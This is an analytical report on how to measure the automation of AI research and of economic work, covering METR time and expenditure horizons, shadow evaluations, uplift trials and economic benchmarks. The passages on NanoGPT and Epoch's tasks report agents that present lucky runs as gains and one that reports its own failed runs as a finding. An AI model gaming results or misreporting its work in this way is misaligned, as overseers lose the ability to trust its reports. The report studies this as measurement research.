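A measure of research automation can easily cover most of a researcher's hours and still miss the decisions that make those hours valuable. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work, which they described as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and interpreting the results. Their examples ranged from designing a model's architecture to selecting training data. Choosing hypotheses and planning were essential but seemed to take much less time than coding and debugging,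 even for senior people. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks divides the work more finely, but the mismatch between the time a task takes and its importance affects every measure below.

Owen also showed the researchers two sample test tasks, one on implementing a well-defined experiment and one on debugging. Six of the eight thought an AI that could do such tasks without help would take over a substantial part of their working hours. One estimated 60%, while another expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Most doubted that AI would be able to do this soon.

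### Tests of research engineering

AI has since reached that level on many tests of this kind. On CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce a published study's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. PaperBench is harder, because agents must replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a score of 21% for the best agent of early 2025. On a matched subset of the papers, it scored 27%, compared with 41% for people. The survey found no later results, so these PaperBench scores are badly out of date.

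Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

A computer can check the answers to all these tests, but an answer that passes may still be unusable. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They judged that about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. If that ratio held for a model with a pass rate of 80%, about 40% of its changes would be usable.

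### METR's time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

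$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If $k$ were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length of tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

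At that pace the test ran out of long tasks. METR noted in a February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. We can locate the curve only if the model fails often enough on long tasks. When it passes almost every task, the estimate of $h$ depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve.

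At the current pace of AI progress, doubling the length of the tasks would keep them useful for only four more months, and METR would have to pay people to spend twice as much time on each. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

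Data was sparse even before models reached the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show that an agent can do whatever a researcher does in two days, because the people whose times METR uses were new to each task. They are closer to freelancers or new hires than to someone who knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

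A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its time horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI company that could identify the first group of tasks could hand them over to the model completely.

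### METR's expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out what the agent costs. An AI that matches a researcher's result after using $50,000 of computation hasn't made research cheaper. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent would improve something by the same amount. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The budget covers staff, the agent's computation and the experiments.

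METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The contest resembles real AI research more than most tests do, and Muon, a training method developed in it, is now widely used. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

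METR then ran agents on a March 2026 version of the code, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from picking out lucky runs, and they vanished when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

At a cost of $2,500 per 1% gain, an agent with a horizon of $3,000 has matched people up to a total gain of about 1.2%, far below the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test. Different starting points probably explain much of the difference, because contestants had already removed most of the obvious waste from NanoGPT, whereas nobody had spent years optimising Anthropic's code.

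Running a successful agent twice may not double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, a second run finds fewer apples, while a person with a ladder can keep going. Agents therefore look best on small budgets. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the curves for agents and people would never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many definitions.

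The estimate is rough. METR's agents had constant access to four large groups of chips and probably wasted much of that capacity, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But METR found that cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizon much, because progress had levelled off. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on NanoGPT. If they do, the agents would look better than they are. The method tests agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do much better than either would alone. As The Decoder pointed out, the paper doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the July figures probably understate what AI could do by the end of the year.

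### Research without a score to improve

In the tests so far, the agent is told what to improve, but researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can handle this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project named CRUX. In a method they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked people who had written the paper to grade the agent's version. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

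They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data has become too different for a model of spreadsheet-like data to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 of credit for running the model, chips for experiments and full web access.

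The agents did nearly all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures:

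- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They dropped reasonable hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats. Their AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents never rethought the research design.
- They didn't back out of dead ends. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goal within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
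- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after five.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, for which it would have rejected them unread.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software reproduced nearly all the failures, so a quirk of one model or tool is less likely to be the cause. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

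In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The work was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

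These results are consistent if AI is good at research with a score and poor at research without one. How much this limits automation depends on how much AI progress comes from each kind, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the rejected papers are weak evidence about how well AI can do the work that matters most to an AI company. But someone still has to decide which score to improve, and an agent that abandons a good idea after a weak test could waste a lot of compute.

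Anthropic has also tried to measure this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A Claude judge, which was told how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the test can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

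Later assessments reached similar conclusions. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI test.

### How much of the work AI already does

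In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder reported over 90%. AI generates about half of new code at Google, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al.).

The share of code written by AI is easy to measure but can rise without saving anyone any work. Suppose engineers write 10,000 lines a month, then get an AI that adds 90,000 lines of dashboards and small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers still spend as long as before writing their own 10,000 lines. The example is extreme, but in a 2025 survey of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work done with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done.

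A better measure would count research work instead of lines of code. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*; KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led, and people still supervised that work.

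This is the nearest public figure to the share of software research that the network model requires, and it rose extremely fast within six months. But the network model weights tasks by cost. If the raters count every task equally, a hundred small repairs led by Claude would outweigh one human decision about a large training run. A model used as a rater may also overestimate another model's contribution. Having human raters check a random sample would show how far the reported level can be trusted. The trend is more reliable than the level, provided that Anthropic kept the same raters and the same definition of "leading".

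The computation a company devotes to running models for its own research would be another good measure of use. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the computation used for customers, because both grow with the company but only the first should jump when AI takes over research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to this computation, and OpenAI's 100-fold figure gives the growth but not the starting level.

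OpenAI has released anecdotes too. In July 2026 it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page document on the new models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this.

### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the progress

If AI writes 90% of the code, it might seem that each researcher can do ten times as much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why this is wrong. If a task takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

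$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A researcher who works 40 hours a week might spend 20 of them on code and 20 on choosing ideas, planning experiments, studying results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90% of her code, and she spends two hours writing the rest and four hours checking the AI's work, coding takes her six hours instead of 20. The same week's work then takes 26 hours instead of 40, which makes her about 1.5 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, she would still need 20 hours for her other work, so her productivity could at most double. A tenfold gain would require coding to be 90% of her job and take no time.

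Progress would speed up by less than her productivity increases. With the earlier weight of one third on labour, research effort rises by only about 15% if everyone does 1.5 times as much work.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, when code becomes cheap, a researcher may build three versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which is best. In a note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR allows for this with a more general formula:

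$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $U$ is the researcher's uplift, $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ is how much faster coding has become, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Setting $\sigma$ to zero gives Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to a researcher who used to spend half her time on code and can now produce it eight times faster.

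| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.5 times |

Kwa applies the formula to a figure from Anthropic, whose typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. At an elasticity of 1, for example, the uplift is $8^{\beta}$, which exceeds 2 if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time.

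Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the quantity of code, not its quality. If the useful output of code rose only fourfold and coding took up a third of researchers' time, the same calculation would give an uplift of 1.6. The eightfold figure is therefore decent evidence of a real gain, but it isn't enough to determine whether researchers have become twice as productive.

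### Do researchers get more done?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to let some people use AI, stop others from using it and compare the results. In a trial of this kind that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The tools they used predate the coding agents of 2026.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. These were probably the people who gained most from it, so the trial would have underestimated AI's effect on productivity. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some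 developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long any one task had taken.

The trial became harder to run because AI had become more useful. If this continues, comparisons with people working without AI may become impossible just when uplift is large enough to matter. METR's new design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that further trains an existing model run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

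That is a large gain for four months of model releases, and calibrating the software feedback loop requires this kind of comparison. But the pilot tested only one task, making code run faster, which is what AI does best. The gain could be much smaller for a researcher deciding what to study. METR should be able to repeat the design with other tasks and each new generation of models.

Most other evidence is self-reported. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, the median estimate of the gain from AI was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. The survey distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, as the worker's team or managers would judge it. For example, someone who builds a dashboard in a tenth of the time has gained a lot of speed but very little value if hardly anyone looks at it.

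Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In the 2025 survey they estimated a productivity boost of 50%, and most said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. In March 2026, 130 people on its research teams gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Five months later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

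The two statements are compatible, because if everyone's output rises fourfold but labour has a weight of only one third in research, total research effort rises about 1.6 times. The company-level judgement is closer to what an early-warning indicator should track, but it rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't check.

### What companies could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation, some of which are about safety and oversight. The table covers six that relate to how much of the research AI does.

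| Measure | What it records | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Hours spent on coding, experiments, directing AI and checking its work | Companies, using software that outside groups could build | Misses time spent thinking away from the screen |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Companies from staff records; outsiders roughly, from sites such as LinkedIn | Depends on funding and strategy as well as automation |
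| Use of compute | Shares going to training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies; outsiders roughly, from spending | More efficient models need less compute for the same work |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies from their accounts; governments through confidential reports | Rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Important decisions | How far AI shaped choices about training runs, budgets and releases | Companies, through a short survey at each approval; governments in confidence | Staff may play down AI's role |
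| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Written rules may differ from practice |

Capital share is the easiest metric to report, because companies already have the figures, but it is also one of the easiest to misread. If a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on compute, its capital share is 67%. If it then doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 80%, even though AI has taken over none of the research. A breakdown of the company's compute use would show whether the extra money went to training or to running AI systems that do research.

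Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable just before full automation, because each person can direct more AI. A company's research headcount might therefore even rise until AI can do the last tasks that require researchers, after which the company would need far fewer. Records of researchers' time would change earlier, as people moved from writing code to checking it. These records look like the best of the six if companies can protect their employees' privacy.

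Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding a more direct measure, the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could list the changes that improved its latest model, estimate how much each contributed, and record whether a person or an AI came up with it. This would be laborious, and many ideas come from both people and AI, but unlike a count of code, it would give little weight to work that did little to improve the model.

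### Could an extreme acceleration go unnoticed?

Better records might still give little warning. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do almost all research tasks while progress was limited by one that only people could do, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that task would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work instantly, research can go at most ten times faster, and at 99% the limit is a hundred times. An indicator that rose from 90% to 99% would appear to level off while the possible speed-up grew tenfold.

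In January 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the conclusions of an expert workshop on the automation of AI research. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or level off. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so CSET warns that new data may not settle the disagreement and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

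For example, suppose AI does 90% of the work at a company and progress is 1.5 times faster. One expert sees proof that the remaining tasks limit progress and will continue to do so. Another expects AI to learn those tasks within a year and progress to speed up dramatically. The measurements fit both views, but evidence on the remaining tasks would distinguish between them. Such evidence includes whether the failures in the shadow evaluations persist in newer models, which is a reason to repeat that expensive test with each generation. CSET still thinks better indicators would give a much clearer picture, and notes that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

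Outside assessors who see a company's internal evidence can't always publish it. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Even with this access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

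Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable and will be hard to overcome with voluntary reporting, because competitors would most like to have the same evidence that evaluators most need, about which methods work and how much AI contributed to them.

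## Measuring the automation of work across the economy

Outsiders can measure the automation of ordinary work much more easily than the automation of AI research, since anyone can pay a freelancer for a logo and compare it with one made by a model. The main difficulty is that the economy contains thousands of kinds of work and each test samples only a few.

### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose work is largely digital, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and meet World Health Organization standards. Experts compare a professional's answer with a model's and choose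 the better one or call it a tie.

When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of its comparisons and tying another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests AI on jobs that freelancers have already finished. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 past projects, and 240 of these passed checks for completeness and quality. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The average project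 took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The best pass rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, partly because testing conditions improved. The earliest agents had one hour and $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours and $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It has also added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it approves the work or the money runs out. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same help but passed only about half as many projects, so Fable 5's lead over it is probably due more to the model than to the testing conditions.

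The budgets also affect whether a client would switch to AI. An agent that spent its full $150 on a $200 project would save the client only a quarter of the price, before counting the time needed to check the work.

### Why the same model can score 84% and 8%

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on GDPval's public tasks, according to Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI, and 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The length of the work may explain the gap. If a project has ten parts and a model does each one well 80% of the time, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$).

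The evidence doesn't support task length as the explanation. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken people and found that models did no worse on the long ones. Current models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons therefore describe models' performance on freelance work poorly, though they work well for software tasks. Results from a third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents, also suggest that task length isn't the explanation. Its tasks, drawn from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take professionals about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. Mercor had refined the tasks to make them harder for models and mixed the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects.

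The kind of output probably matters more than length. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing in ordinary office files. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a grader can see or hear, so more of its projects involve video, product design and 3D models, where AI is weaker. Brand and Burnham note that the agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable software. This may have lowered their scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with a better set-up and more time.

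The graders may also apply different standards. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are told to judge work as a reasonable client would. Brand and Burnham could not tell what OpenAI does to stop GDPval's expert graders from rewarding a polished appearance.

Some models also seem to be overfit to GDPval's public tasks. Mercor added its own tasks to the test and scored the same models on both sets.

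| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last place to first on the new tasks, whereas every model should have lost a similar amount if the tasks were simply harder. Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 by a wide margin on the Remote Labor Index, whose scored projects are mostly private. Both results suggest that scores on the public tasks have become a poor guide even to which model is better. Mercor has a commercial interest in selling new tests, but anyone with a private set of tasks could check its result.

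#### Can AI do the grading?

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. The Center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models' projects, then tried it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

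In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and supplied a crude, misshapen 3D model with it. A judge has to open the model in design software to catch this, and AI is still bad at using such software.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress cheaply between human evaluations. But using its scores to trigger action would be dangerous. If a government had promised to act when AI could do 15% of the projects, the judge's scores would have triggered that action for two models that were far below that level.

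### One employer's own tasks

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model one fixed request and everything it needs to fulfil it, whereas most employees have to find out what their manager wants, locate the right files and remember what the organisation decided last month. Epoch AI tried to capture more of this by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score is the percentage of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the model met, and 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

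Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining requirements may be much harder. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who submitted this work would have to start again, even if the code ran well.

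In November, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But on Epoch AI's own work, Hong gave Fable 5.2 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but not as well as an employee.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, which suits benchmarks, than on tasks requiring judgement. Two models can therefore be equally good at what benchmarks measure but differ in the other skills a job needs. However, the sample has only 11 tasks, so a model that scored perfectly on two tasks where another model scored zero would lead by 18 points even if they tied on the rest.

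Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from this test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has learned, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. Counting the removed tasks separately would solve this.

### Counting tasks or counting wages

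GDPval has 30 tasks for every occupation, whether it employs millions of people or a few thousand. This is a sensible way to measure the breadth of a model's abilities, but estimating how much of the economy AI could automate requires weighting the tasks by what employers pay for them, as the network model of growth does.

Suppose an insurer's claims department has ten tasks, and AI can do the six simplest.

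| Work | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging claims, sorting photographs, sending standard letters and similar | 6 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Assessing damage, negotiating repairs, settling disputes | 3 | 300 | $30 | $9,000 | No |
| Investigating fraud | 1 | 140 | $50 | $7,000 | No |

AI can do 60% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 31% of the hours and 20% of the wages. If a new model then learns to investigate fraud, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 60% to 70%, while the wage-weighted share rises from 20% to 55%. An evaluator who counted tasks would first overstate the extent of automation and then understate the most important advance.

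The Remote Labor Index allows a similar calculation, because Scale Labs also records how much an agent would have earned on the projects it completed. Half the projects cost $200 or less, and the full set cost about $144,000. An agent that successfully completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most 17% of the money.

Wages also change once AI takes over a task. Evaluators could therefore publish the share twice, once weighted by wages from before AI to show how much of the old work AI had taken over, and once weighted by current spending to show how much firms still pay for the remaining work.

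### Measuring what people use AI for

Tests can't show whether people have changed how they work. The Anthropic Economic Index uses conversations with Claude as evidence of such changes. A model matches each conversation in a sample to the closest task in O*NET, and Anthropic adds up the results by occupation. For example, a request to draft a letter refusing an insurance claim counts towards the work of claims handlers.

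Someone who asks Claude to draft a claims letter might be a claims handler or a student practising business letters. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies the work in a conversation, not the user's occupation, and covers the users of only one company's models. It also doesn't measure how many claims letters are written without Claude. If claims letters double as a share of conversations, handlers could now be leaving most of their letters to Claude, or they could have gone from 1% of their letters to 2%.

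Anthropic has since added estimates of whether Claude succeeded at the task, which help in working out how much time its use saves. Suppose a letter takes a handler an hour to write, while asking Claude for one and checking it takes 20 minutes. If the letter is usable three times in four, the average time per letter falls from 60 minutes to 35, including the letters she still has to write herself. If it is usable one time in three, she saves nothing, although the number of conversations is just as high. The estimates come from a model that is given only the conversation, so they can't account for a lawyer later rejecting the letter.

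Surveys can cover people who use any company's AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But measures of AI use depend heavily on the unit. If 70% of firms use AI, 30% of the workers in those firms use it, and those workers use it for 10% of their hours, AI is involved in only about 2% of all working hours. All of these figures are accurate, but the share of hours is much more useful than the share of firms for forecasting economic impact, and a survey could ask about it directly.

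The revenue of AI companies is harder to exaggerate, because customers have to pay. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that revenue at the leading developers has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that would bring their annual revenue to roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But revenue excludes free use, and it doesn't show how much comes from AI doing paid work. It also understates growth in the amount of work when prices fall. If a company sold ten times as much AI labour at half the price, its revenue would rise only fivefold.

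### Computing capacity as a ceiling

The supply of chips limits how much work AI models can do, however capable they become. Evaluators can estimate this upper limit on automation a year or two ahead from orders for chip components.

Li and Bye use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of advanced AI chips, because memory supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then multiply this number by the number of agents that one chip can run at the same time. An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. The chips could run enough of today's best agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with around 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could supply the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

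The estimate counts hours of work and does not adjust for quality. An agent that spends a day producing a misshapen 3D model adds 24 hours to the total without replacing any human work. Companies will also use many of the chips for training and research. If only a fifth of the computing served paying customers, the range for the best agents would fall to 28 to 140 million full-time workers, still comparable to the number of all American knowledge workers.

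At current prices, that fifth would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, well above the $1 trillion that current revenue growth implies. So either demand will have to grow even faster than it has, or prices will fall, or many chips will go unused. As of 2026, the evidence pointed to a shortage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, AI tends to be used for the work that pays best, and Kan and colleagues think many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

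Evaluators should track both the raw speed of chips and the amount of work they can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Tracking computing capacity alone would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents by almost half.

The limit that chip capacity sets on the number of AI agents is most informative while it is low. When the world's chips could run only a few million agents, evaluators could safely rule out the automation of most office work that year, whatever the benchmark results. By the end of 2027, chip capacity will probably no longer rule this out, at least in the United States. Evaluators will then learn little from chip figures about how soon automation will happen, and will have to rely on the other measures.

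### What the economic statistics show

If AI were already doing a large share of ordinary work, we would expect output per hour to rise faster, some occupations to lose jobs, and perhaps workers to receive a smaller share of national income. As of late 2026, broad employment figures showed little sign of this, and nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had noticed no effect.

The 0.8% gain those executives expected over the next three years is a little under 0.3% a year. American output per hour has typically grown by about 1.9% a year, so normal economic fluctuations could easily hide an effect that small. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI had not yet transformed most firms, but much weaker evidence that it had had no effect.

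Labour's share of income would be an even slower signal. If AI took over tasks that earn 5% of all wages, and the workers who had done them earned nothing elsewhere, the American share would fall from about 60% to 57%. In practice most of those workers would find other work, so the fall would be smaller. A fall could also have other causes, such as higher profits in industries with little competition. The labour share is important for judging who benefits from automation, but it can't give early warning of it.

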